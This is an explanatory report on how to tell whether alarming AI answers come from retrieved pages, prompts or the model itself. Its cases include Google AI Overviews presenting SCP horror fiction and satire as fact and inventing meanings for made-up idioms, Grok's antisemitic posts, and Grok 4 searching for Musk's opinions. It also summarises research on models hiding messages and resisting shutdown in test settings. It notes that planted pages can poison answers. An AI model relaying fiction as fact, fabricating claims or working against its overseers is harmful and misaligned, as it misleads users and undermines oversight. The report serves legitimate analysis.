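# When retrieved or quoted text is mistaken for an AI model's own misbehaviour

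## Where the words in an AI answer come from

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many products that people now use to look things up combine a language model with a search engine. The system fetches web pages and gives their text to the model, which writes an answer from it. The answer can then contain sentences that a stranger wrote, perhaps as a joke or as fiction. A reader who sees only the answer may mistake those sentences for the model's own opinions or intentions. People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a web page for something the model would have written anyway.

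In June 2026, a Google search for "SCP-426" brought up an AI Overview, the machine-written summary above the search results, in the voice of a toaster. Harrison Dupré reported in *Google’s AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities Are Real* that the summary began "Hello, I am SCP-426". According to the summary, people who spend more than two months near the toaster come to see themselves as toasters, and some had hurt or killed themselves trying to behave like one, for instance by stuffing themselves with 10 kg of bread. In a screenshot, the system seems to be confused about what it is and to discuss self-harm calmly.

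Much of Google's summary comes from *SCP-426*, a horror story on the SCP Wiki. It is written as a laboratory file, one of many that volunteers have written about objects held by an imaginary agency. In the story, people can mention the toaster only in the first person, so the whole file is written that way. It contains the greeting, the two-month limit, the windowless chamber and a woman who dies after eating nearly 10 kg of bread. It does not describe the toaster as "four-slice" or "retro", as Google's summary does. Those words may have come from another page, or the model may have added them.

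### Context and parametric knowledge

The context is all the text a model can refer to when it writes an answer. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. The context holds the service operator's instructions, the user's messages, any pages or files the system has fetched, and the results of tools such as a search or a calculation. Earlier turns of the conversation also stay in it, including the model's own replies. The guide, which dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.6, gives a standard capacity of 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That is enough for hundreds of pages by people the user has never heard of, and the user often sees only the question and the reply.

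Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training and can produce without any document. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model that answers without retrieving documents can draw only on this knowledge, its instructions and the conversation.

A search-connected system adds a retrieval step, in which it fetches pages or documents and puts them into the context. According to Google's advice to website owners, the ordinary search ranking selects relevant pages, and the system then uses the information on them to generate the response. The model also writes its own searches. If a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, it might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", so the context can contain pages that answer questions the user never typed. Google's *AI features and your website* adds that the company's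 models look for more supporting pages while generating the response. The links beside an answer therefore do not reliably show what text the model had when it generated the words.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that separates the two sources. The researchers gave a model a one-sentence document and a factual question, such as the capital of France. They told it to follow the document if it was relevant, even against its own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from memory. When the document is "Snow melted slowly on the hills", the model answers "Paris", which can only come from its parameters. When the document says the capital is Tokyo, the model answers "Tokyo", which can only come from the context. When the document correctly names Paris, the model again answers "Paris", and this answer is identical to the one from memory.

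### What counts as a disposition

When an AI model gives an alarming answer, people usually worry that it may reflect a lasting disposition. A disposition is a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of contexts, such as to flatter, refuse, deceive or resist being switched off. A single answer comes from a single context, so it can be evidence for a disposition but cannot show the pattern across contexts.

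How far models have dispositions is an open question. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for comparing the value alignment of different models, tested five models under one neutral set of instructions and four that assigned a persona, such as a utilitarian or a Taoist. The instructions explained 79% of the variance in the scores, and the choice of model explained 21%. The paper takes the 21% as a sign that models have tendencies that persist across prompts. The personas were meant to shift the scores, so the split would probably be different in ordinary use. A more sceptical paper, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), reached the conclusion in its title after testing dozens of models with questionnaires and decision tasks.

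*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tries to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of its surroundings. It uses 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could hide one that recommends discontinuing the AI. The researchers independently varied 12 features of each setting, including the instructions, a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and those of the humans, over 628,653 runs with 23 models. They call such behaviour "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned", because "misaligned" implies that the behaviour follows from values that differ from human ones, and their observations often allow other explanations.

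One result shows why the caution is sensible. Recent Claude models failed to send an email the user had asked for much more often when the setting included a goal conflict, and practically never failed without one. In the transcripts, the models had often gone back to the user for clarification before sending anything. A conscientious assistant might do the same, but the failure rate alone can look like a model working against its user.

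Observers of such cases are prone to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what someone does by their character and neglecting the situation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) cites Ross's 1977 definition and an experimental method that Jones and Harris introduced in 1967. In Jones and Harris's work, people who read an essay tended to attribute its opinions to the writer even when they knew that somebody else had assigned the position. A model that summarises a web page is in much the same position as that writer.

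### Relayed content, context-induced behaviour and model-originated behaviour

Relayed content is a claim or phrase already in the context that the model repeated or paraphrased. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain produced some on purpose. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, he published a page on his own website claiming he was a world-champion hot-dog eater, and by the next day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating it. The well-known Google answers that recommended glue on pizza and a daily helping of rocks were also relayed content.

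Context-induced behaviour is output that does not appear in the context but that the model would not have produced without it. For example, someone pastes a long, sarcastic forum thread into a chatbot, asks how to fix a cracked phone screen, and gets sneering advice. None of the sentences in the advice appear in the thread, but the chatbot answers plainly and politely when asked the same question on its own. The effect can also be harder to predict. When Järviniemi and colleagues added filler unrelated to the task, Anthropic's models behaved worse and Meta's behaved better.

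Model-originated behaviour is output that the model also produces when the suspected outside text is absent. For example, a user asks a chatbot with no search function for a book about the history of a small village, and it gives a plausible title and author, neither of which exists. The chatbot made up the book without any retrieved or attached text, though a reader might have blamed a bookseller's catalogue if the user had attached one.

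One answer can mix text from several origins, so *CiteEval* (2025), a scheme for judging how well AI answers cite their sources, asks for a label on every sentence. The labels show whether a sentence rephrases the user's query, rests on the retrieved passages, follows from earlier sentences in the answer, or comes from the model's own knowledge. There is no label for context-induced behaviour. If a retrieved thread provoked the model to sneer, the sneer would be attributed to the model itself, because no passage contains it. This does no harm in a study of citations, but anyone who used such labels to judge a model's character would blame the model for too much.

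The source of an answer is harder to identify when the text in the context was also in the training data. The toaster story is a popular page on the open web, and Google's model may well have been trained on it, so a word-for-word match with the page doesn't show whether the model read the story during the search or recalled it. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) named this problem in *The Attribution Blind Spot*. They tested nine models on Wikipedia passages from before and after a cut-off, so that some passages had been in the training data and others had not. Standard measures of how familiar a text is to a model barely told the two groups apart, scoring 0.55 to 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's internal state with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95, but this only detects whether the model was trained on the passage, not whether a particular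 answer came from memory or from the document.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested existing methods for tracing an answer to its context. Where the context overlapped with the model's knowledge, all of them performed near chance at telling the two sources apart. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three small models, using examples in which only one source could have supplied the answer. When the models then answered questions that either source could answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. If that holds for larger systems, a model given a document mostly uses it, and a close match between the page and the answer is decent evidence that the model is relaying the page. However,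 the figure is a classifier's estimate for short factual answers, which is far from proof about a search product.

### How the source changes the inference

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a size on the effect of a misread source. Applied to a disposition, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(output | disposition, context) / P(output | no disposition, context)

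The vertical bar means "given". Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds an observer would give before seeing the output, and the posterior odds are the odds the observer should give afterwards. The fraction compares how likely the output would be, in that context, from a model with the disposition and from one without it.

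Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot is disposed to be hostile to its users. The chatbot then produces a hostile statement that also appears on a page it had retrieved. A hostile model would have written the statement with probability 0.5, and a harmless model summarising the page would have written it with probability 0.4. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.25, so the odds of hostility rise from 1 to 19 to 1.25 to 19. That is a probability of about 6%, so the observer has learned almost nothing about whether the chatbot is hostile.

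A second observer starts with the same prior and reads the same words, but sees only a screenshot and wrongly thinks that the model spoke unprompted. A hostile model might still have written the statement with probability 0.5, but a harmless one would have done so with probability of, say, 0.001. The likelihood ratio is now 500, so the odds that the model is hostile become 500 to 19, a probability of about 96%.

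The gap comes entirely from the denominator, the chance that a model without the disposition would have written the same thing. People easily forget this number because it concerns a harmless model that they are not looking at. It can be very high. In an experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, all four models gave the planted false answer in at least 92% of the runs with a false document. Their instructions required this, so the answers are little evidence that the models are disposed to get capitals wrong.

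Whether an answer drawn from a source is evidence of misbehaviour also depends on which tendency is in question. Once traced to the story, the toaster answer is poor evidence that Google's model is confused about its identity, but rather good evidence that it passes on fiction as fact. The Next Web's *Google’s AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) points out that the SCP site carries a clear disclaimer, so a system that checked what kind of page it had found would have been much less likely to write that answer.

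### What a misread source costs

An engineer who misidentifies the source of a chatbot's words will make the wrong repair. Brink and colleagues open with the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer that he had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline had to pay. If a chatbot takes a false rule from an outdated page, the company should correct the page. But if the rule came from the model's parameters, the chatbot might repeat it to the next customer even after the company corrected every page it owns. Likewise, blocking one page won't fix a model that is itself hostile, and further training against hostility does little if the search step keeps fetching hostile pages.

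Mistaking relayed text for the model's own behaviour also leads to wrong estimates of how often it will recur. Relayed content comes back whenever a query retrieves the page, and it can disappear overnight if the page or its ranking changes, even if the model stays the same. Harrison Dupré found at least 20 SCP entries that Google's summaries presented as fact. The Next Web notes that when the site Digital Trends repeated some of the searches, some of the summaries now correctly labelled the creatures as fictional. Neither result is much evidence of how often the same model would claim to be a toaster in an unrelated conversation. Behaviour that originates in the model doesn't depend on queries that retrieve a particular page, so blocking a page doesn't change how often it occurs.

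Misidentifying the cause of a behaviour most affects predictions for other settings, because explanations that fit the observed case equally well can lead to different predictions elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues give the example of a model that resists being shut down in a test. It may have a general drive to preserve itself, or it may be easy to push into almost any behaviour with a scenario designed for the purpose, in which case self-preservation plays no special role. To tell these apart, they suggest varying whether the model is under threat and watching what changes.

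The SCP summaries allow a rough version of such a test. If the toaster answer came from a model confused about its own identity, the first person should turn up in its summaries of other SCP creatures too. If the model was relaying the page, each summary should be in the same grammatical person as its story. The summaries that Harrison Dupré quotes for other creatures, such as a severed head that crawls along the seabed, are in the third person. This fits relaying much better, though there are only a few published examples, and nobody outside Google has seen the context in which the model wrote them.

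### Excusing the model by mistake

The same formula covers the opposite mistake. Suppose the chatbot wrote its hostile statement with nothing similar in the context. The correct probabilities are then 0.5 and 0.001, and the chance of a hostile disposition is about 96%. An observer who has read about the toaster assumes that this statement must also have come from a web page, uses 0.5 and 0.4 instead, stays at about 6% and investigates no further. This error is as large as the earlier one, and it may be more dangerous if the model controls anything important.

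The mistake is easiest to make when the system did retrieve a page on the subject. Suppose it had retrieved an article about hostile chatbots that did not contain the statement. The article might raise the chance that a harmless model would write such a thing from 0.001 to 0.01, again as an illustration. The ratio would then be 50 and the posterior about 72%. The observer should be less sure that the model misbehaved than if the context had been empty, but would still be far from able to clear it.

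A suspicious document in the context does not by itself excuse a model's output. Whether it does depends on how much more likely the document would make that output in a model with no disposition to misbehave. Investigators cannot tell this from reading the document, so they have to measure it by running the model again with and without the document.

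## Satire and forum jokes in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024 Google announced AI Overviews for everyone in the United States, and within a couple of weeks people were sharing screenshots of absurd advice. Fortune (2024) quotes two answers. One recommended eating "the right rocks" for their minerals, and the other suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to keep cheese on a pizza. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, attributed such answers to articles in the Onion, a satirical newspaper, and jokes on the discussion site Reddit.

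### From joke to answer

An overview appears only when it would add something to the ordinary results and Google has high confidence in the answer, according to the company's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). The wording of the search also matters. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches and got an overview for 64.7% of those worded as questions, against 9.5% of the rest. For questions beginning with "how", the rate was 84.3%. "How many rocks should I eat?" is a question of this kind, though the system may have behaved differently in 2024.

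Few web pages seriously address how many rocks a person should eat, because hardly anyone needs to be told not to eat them. The question is therefore a data void, a topic with so little reliable material that a search returns jokes, spam or propaganda. In a blog post about the odd results, Google wrote that practically nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread. Comedians have a reason to write about the subject and doctors don't, so ranking pages by how well they match the question will put the joke at the top.

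Google's system chose a page on the website of ResFrac, a geology software company. The page, *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), reproduces a paragraph of the Onion's article and links to the rest. ResFrac posted it because the geologist in the Onion's photograph was one of the company's advisers. Being on a geology company's website may have made the page look authoritative, but nobody outside Google knows whether that affected the choice.

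Someone who opens the Onion's website sees the paper's name and a page of other jokes. The text of ResFrac's copy names the Onion only in a note that the company added in May 2024, so a program that read the page before then had to identify the joke from its content. There were plenty of clues, such as the tip about hiding loose rocks in ice cream and the Americans who went to hospital after trying to eat boulders. Similarly, a sarcastic forum reply may be obvious in its thread but look like a cooking tip on its own.

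Google doesn't publish what its system removes from a page before the model receives the text. Programs that prepare web pages for analysis often keep only the main article. Xu and colleagues did this in their study, discarding headers, footers and menus, where a site may well put its disclaimer.

In the Onion's article, an invented Dr. Joseph Granger calls rocks an important source of vitamins and minerals. When the model rewrote the passage for the overview, it left out the doctor and stated the health benefit as fact, with a link to the page. Google built overviews to show only information "backed up by top web results", and the rocks answer met that standard because a web page supported it. Google's blog post describes the overview as having "faithfully linked" to one of the only websites on the subject.

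### Google's explanation and repairs

Google's post attributes most bad overviews to a misread query, a misread nuance of language on a page, or a shortage of good pages. In its note, ResFrac instead calls the episode a case study in "the training of large language models". The evidence favours Google's explanation, because the overview linked to ResFrac's obscure copy and closely followed its wording in the sentence about minerals.

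Google made more than a dozen changes. According to the examples in its post, it improved the detection of nonsensical queries, limited satire and humour, restricted the use of forum posts in answers that could mislead, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. Most of these measures keep jokes from reaching the model or prevent an overview from appearing. None of the examples involves improving the model's ability to recognise a joke that does reach it.

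The repairs didn't work at once. The glue advice was still appearing in June 2024, and some later overviews cited news stories about the original mistake. By 2026 the system used forums and social media sparingly. Xu and colleagues found that these platforms accounted for 14.2% of the links in overviews, and Reddit alone for under 1%, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. There is no comparable figure from May 2024, so it is hard to say how much the repairs contributed.

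Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million distinct queries with an overview violated its content policies. Those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so the figure does not measure how often an overview presented a joke as fact.

The same post warned that many of the screenshots in circulation were fakes. Some showed dangerous advice about depression, smoking during pregnancy or leaving dogs in cars, and Google wrote that those overviews had never appeared. Anyone investigating an alarming answer therefore has to consider whether a model wrote it at all. Google had an obvious interest in calling the screenshots fake, and outsiders can't inspect its records. But there is evidence from outside Google for the rocks answer, since ResFrac acknowledged that Google had listed its page as a source.

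Google advised people who saw a screenshot of a bad answer to run the search themselves. This is sensible on the day the screenshot appears, but it becomes less useful over time. If the bad answer doesn't appear, Google may have fixed it or may never have given it.

### The SCP Foundation summaries

Social media users first noticed the toaster answer in June 2026. Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the news site Futurism, then searched for other SCP stories and found the 20 or more summaries that presented them as fact. For SCP-565, or "Ed's Head", the overview described a human head that crosses the seafloor on its own exposed brain matter and behaves like a coral crab, and it gave the crab's Latin name. It named the dead man as Edward Belltram, citing DNA and dental records, and recommended the "official SCP-565 Document". When Futurism ran the same search, the result pointed to a YouTube cartoon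 as a "quick and highly accurate animated overview" of how the head moves.

Other summaries described a deadly stretch of road and a wasp-like parasite that makes its victims see a fairy. Another, on SCP-922, gave August 2009 as the discovery date of an event that alters memories and creates duplicate people. Some overviews mentioned "lore" or the SCP "universe", which a fan would recognise as a sign of fiction but a child who had seen a frightening clip might not. Google didn't immediately reply to Futurism's questions.

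The shortage of good pages that explains the rocks answer doesn't quite explain these answers. Someone who types "SCP-565" almost certainly wants the story, so the story is the right top result. The web has plenty of material about SCP creatures, but no zoologist has published a paper saying that the head isn't real. The SCP Wiki's toaster entry doesn't contain the word "fiction", because the site's disclaimer is elsewhere. A model that received only the entry would have had to recognise it as fiction from the writing or from its training.

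The toaster answer looks the most like AI misbehaviour. Language models can play characters, and Google warns in its 2025 document that AI Mode, a separate and more conversational search feature, may appear to take on a "persona" if a user prompts it to. Here the user typed only a code. An answer that opens with "Hello, I am" and moves on to people killing themselves can easily look like a character the model made up.

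The story supplies both the toaster character and the reason for the first person. Its first-person rule affects even people who have never heard of the toaster. In one experiment in the file, a man who doesn't know what is in the chamber guesses, "I'm probably some huge monster holed up in there." The joke depends on every writer using the first person, and Google's summary used it too.

Most of the summary is paraphrase. For example, the story's "a chamber with no windows" became a "windowless containment chamber" in the overview. The model reworded the sentences but kept the "I", when a careful summary would have changed it to "it" and explained the joke. The model may have carried the pronoun over mechanically, or it may have treated the story's rule as an instruction for its own answer, and the published text fits both explanations.

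### An unsuccessful attempt to repeat the searches

Pranob Mehrotra of the technology site Digital Trends could not reproduce Futurism's results, according to the Ukrainian news report *AI Overviews потрапив у пастку фанатської фантастики* from 24tv.ua. His search for SCP-565 brought up no overview, and AI Mode called the head a fictional anomaly. His searches for other SCP entries didn't confirm Futurism's findings either.

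The Next Web's account suggests that the same searches were now producing correct labels, but 24tv.ua and WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) both attribute the label on SCP-565 to AI Mode. According to Google's 2025 document, AI Mode uses more advanced models than overviews do and will probably give different answers and links for the same query. A correct answer from AI Mode is therefore weak evidence that anyone had repaired the overviews.

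Google may have fixed the problem in the days between the two attempts, or the overviews may appear on some searches and not on others. Futurism's identical searches had already produced different text. If a faulty overview appeared on one search in three, four independent searches would all fail to show it about 20% of the time, so a handful of clean results would prove little. The examples could also have been faked, but that is hard to believe of 20 cases from a named reporter who was following up what strangers had already posted.

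If Google did change something, the missing overview for SCP-565 doesn't show which part of the system it changed. The quickest repair would be to stop overviews from appearing for SCP codes, but the model would still be just as likely to present a horror story as fact if it received one some other way. Futurism's article doesn't give the total number of searches behind its 20 cases, so readers can't use it to calculate a failure rate from before the supposed repair.

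### Explanations of sayings that nobody says

Besides explaining two bad answers, Google's 2024 post claimed that overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, in the way that other language model products might. The 2025 document repeats the claim. If this is right, a strange overview nearly always has a source, and an investigator who can't find one should suspect that they missed it before suspecting that the model made something up.

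In April 2025 people found they could easily test AI Overviews by typing an invented phrase into Google, followed by the word "meaning". The best-known example is "You can't lick a badger twice". According to the overview in Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, it means that nobody can trick a person a second time. Belshaw's *You can't lick a badger twice* reproduces a passage describing it as a sentence that probably no human had uttered before the previous week. Willison invented "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" on the spot and got a confident explanation, in which the swan stands for something small and harmless. The two links beside it led to unrelated pages about "black swan" events.

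No page could have explained these sayings, because they didn't exist. The user's question contributed to the mistake, since asking what a saying means implies that it is real, and Engadget blames the model for accepting that premise. But the user didn't supply a meaning, so the one in the overview came from the model.

The retrieved pages may have contributed in some cases. When the news outlet SAN searched for the meaning of "milk the thunder", the overview cited a language school's article that never mentions the phrase but, as SAN's *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* points out, does explain "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk". A model could have assembled its explanation from those two idioms. If it produced much the same explanation without the article, the invention would be the model's own. SAN's later search brought up entirely different sources,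 which hints that the answer didn't depend on any one page.

In a statement printed in Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025), Google described such searches as nonsensical. They were, but Google had listed better detection of nonsensical queries among its repairs a year earlier. *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that overviews still often appear when Google can't match a query to specific pages. Some now suggest that the query was a typo or random keyboard input, which is a sensible response when there is no source.

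Answers about the same subject can also contain both relayed and invented material. PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb* recounts that the novelist Chuck Wendig, who has no cat, searched in December 2025 for whether he had one. The overview's answer was that he had a cat called Boomba. It cited a site called "Wengie Wiki", so the system may have confused him with someone else. According to the overviews in later searches, Boomba had died and Wendig had adopted a cat called Franken. Google cited his blog for this, although he had never used either name there.

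Wendig then wrote a post about the affair and joked that he had a cat named Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who spoke limited Cantonese. Six weeks later, Google's overviews were presenting Sir Mewlington as real. They were relaying a joke that anyone could find in the post. The model seems to have invented Franken, however, even though that overview linked to the same blog. A link to a website is therefore poor evidence that an overview's claims came from it.

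### How many claims the cited pages support

Anecdotes like these can't show how often overviews contain unsupported claims. Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis measured this in the spring of 2026. Over 40 days, they submitted searches trending in the United States and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to break the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages, which produced 98,020 verdicts.

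| Verdict on the claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| The cited pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
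| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for Coachella 2026 |

The last three rows total about 11%. WashU (2026), the university's own summary of the research, advises readers to treat this as an upper limit. The researchers didn't collect the text of social media and video pages, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that linked to such a page were in fact supported there, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers fetched them. The automatic checker seems reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they sampled, and the other two were too favourable to Google.

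A claim that no cited page mentions may still come from a page that the system retrieved but didn't link, or from one of Google's own databases. The audit shows how often the cited pages, which a reader can check, don't support an answer, but the model will have made up only some of those unsupported claims.

The audit tested whether the cited pages support a claim, not whether the claim is true, so it also wasn't designed to catch the mistakes in the rocks and toaster answers. An overview that faithfully repeated the story of Ed's Head would score almost perfectly. The toaster summary would lose marks for "four-slice" and "retro" if it cited only the story, but it would gain marks for saying that people who live with the toaster come to believe they are toasters.

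*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis that the New York Times commissioned from the start-up Oumi, which found overviews accurate about 90% of the time. The audit's similar figure of 89% is the share of claims with support, and whether those claims are true needs a separate test.

Google's statement is more accurate for individual claims than for whole overviews. Most individual claims have a visible source, so "generally" is fair, but only 41.9% of the overviews that the researchers could check had support for every claim. An overview contained 13 claims on average, and if unsupported claims fell at random, only about 22% of overviews of that length would have none. The unsupported claims must therefore cluster, so an overview with one is more likely than average to have others.

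The sample also leaves out many of the kinds of query where jokes cause errors. The searches were all popular ones, and about half concerned sport. A topic like a basketball tournament gets enough serious reporting that an AI Overview has no need to draw on satire. The researchers caution that results may differ for rarer queries, and questions about eating rocks or the meaning of new proverbs are very rare. Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, is more cautious than the company's defence of its design and warns that answers may include mistakes.

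### Credulity as a disposition

Tracing an answer to a joke explains only part of the system's error. The Onion published its article as satire, and the SCP writers publish on a site with a disclaimer. Google's system left out that context and presented the contents of their pages as fact. It could have used the same SCP page to write "In a horror story on the SCP Wiki, a severed head crawls along the seabed", which is true. The model itself left out the opening words that make this sentence true, even if every other word came from the story.

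Willison calls gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs" (large language models). Gullibility here means a tendency to accept what a text states without considering what kind of text it is. It can be a disposition, as hostility or flattery can, if it appears across a range of contexts. Over two years, Google's overviews have treated a newspaper satire, a forum joke, horror fiction and a novelist's imaginary cat as fact, and they have also accepted false premises from users. People can exploit this tendency by planting pages. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports one alleged fraud of this kind.

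It is unclear how strong this tendency is, because journalists collect failures and people rarely share screenshots of correct overviews, such as one that describes the Onion as a satirical paper. AI Mode's answer about SCP-565 also counts against Willison's "all", since a system built on a language model recognised the story as fiction. A proper test would give a model a large set of pages, including some fiction in the style of official reports, and count how often it mistook fiction for fact or fact for fiction.

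Others would blame the search engine. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, overviews still use the older systems for finding and ranking pages, and a separate AI combines the results into a summary. On this view, the model has little control over what it summarises, and the fault lies in the search results. Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries* quotes a similar criticism from Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who argued that Google had wrongly assumed that its page ranking favours accurate results.

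This argument is strong for the rocks answer, because the search gave the model only a joke to answer a question about diet. Even so, the model could have declined to repeat the joke if it had taken account of the boulders. The argument is much weaker for the SCP summaries, because the search found the page that the user wanted. Better ranking would have returned the same story, so only a change in how the model summarised it could have made the answer true. The model also has some influence over which pages are retrieved, since it writes some of the searches itself.

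A better defence of the model is that it may have been following its instructions. Google doesn't publish what it tells the model to do with the pages. If the model is told to report their contents and add nothing, it could present Ed's Head as real even if it could identify it as fiction. Google could then correct the problem by rewriting the badly written instruction. To check whether the model was credulous or only following instructions, Google could give it the same page and ask whether the events in it really happened. A credulous model would answer that they did.

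## Models that retrieve reports about themselves

Journalists who report a bad AI answer usually quote it, often next to the question that produced it. Search engines then index the article. If somebody later asks the same question, few pages will match it better than that article, so the AI system may retrieve it and give the bad answer again. The model may only be repeating the article's quotation, even though it looks as if the original fault has returned.

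In June 2024, Google's AI Overviews repeated its earlier advice to put glue on pizza, which began as a joke on Reddit. According to 9to5Google, a developer called Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza" and got an answer that drew on news coverage of the original advice. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, adds that the overview cited a Business Insider article about the fiasco. An article has to repeat advice in order to mock it, and the overview repeated the advice without the mockery.

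Google had already stopped overviews from appearing for the searches that first produced the glue answer, but McMillen worded his search differently. Roytburg compares the result to "Google bombing", a prank of the 2000s in which people linked a page to chosen words until it topped the results for them. Nobody planned the glue loop, though, and the journalists who fed it were trying to expose the error.

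### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on the social network X. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By the following Tuesday, it was praising Hitler, making antisemitic remarks about a surname and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Some of these posts were unprovoked.

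xAI attributed the posts to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's account. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought back some outdated instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI then ran ablations, in which it removed parts of the instructions to see how the output changed, and identified three lines as the cause. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and told it to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused. If that is right, the posts were context-induced behaviour.

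Outsiders could check little of this apart from the timing. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, which fits NPR's observation that Grok had stopped giving text answers by Tuesday afternoon. xAI ran the experiments internally, and Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in the system prompt history it had published.

NPR suspected a different instruction, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI added it over the weekend and removed it on the Tuesday. xAI evidently didn't think it was the cause, because a version of it remained in the revised prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

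xAI blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, but Musk, its owner, was less sure. In a post of 12 July that Maginative (2025) quotes, he complained that he had spent hours on the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be partly right. An ablation can show that Grok wouldn't have written the posts without the three lines, but not that the same lines would make any model praise Hitler. A model doesn't normally need to do that to be engaging. xAI could have tested whether the model mattered by giving the same lines and threads to another company's model.

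Grok also produced explanations, which are poor evidence. It first described the name as "pure satire". After xAI's apology, it told a user that "deprecated code" had turned it into an "unwitting echo for extremist posts". The phrase "deprecated code" appears in xAI's statement, so Grok was probably repeating the company's explanation rather than confirming it.

### Searching for Musk's opinion

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and allowed it one word. In his video, which Gizmodo describes, the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views" appears while the model works. Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel". According to MacRumors, 54 of those 64 citations concerned Musk's views, so at least 25 of the web pages must have been about him too.

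In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports that he bought a subscription and got the same behaviour on his first attempt. Grok shows users a summary of its reasoning, which in his run began with statements that Grok has no personal opinions and that the question was controversial. The model then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" on the subject, and again answered "Israel".

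The opinion may well have come from the pages, but the model itself initiated the search for it. There is no earlier search in Willison's log, so none of Musk's posts were in the context when the model wrote the query. The system prompt, which Willison got Grok to print, doesn't mention Musk either. It includes an instruction to look for sources that represent all parties to a controversy, and a search of one man's posts doesn't follow that instruction.

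The wording of the question affected Grok's response. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long table comparing both sides. When another user tried the original wording, Grok searched for its own previously reported position and answered "Palestine". Willison suggests that the model has "a weird sense of identity" and that, when asked for its opinion, it looks for what it or its owner has said before.

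This looks like a narrow disposition. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but none for a question about the best type of mango. On 13 July xAI wrote in a system prompt comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so the company seems to have accepted that the problem was at least partly in the model.

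Anyone with a subscription could watch the searches happen, so outsiders didn't have to rely on xAI to confirm them. The motive is less certain. xAI said in a statement on 15 July that Grok looked up Musk's views "to align itself with the company", but the only motive given in the reasoning that Willison published is that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence".

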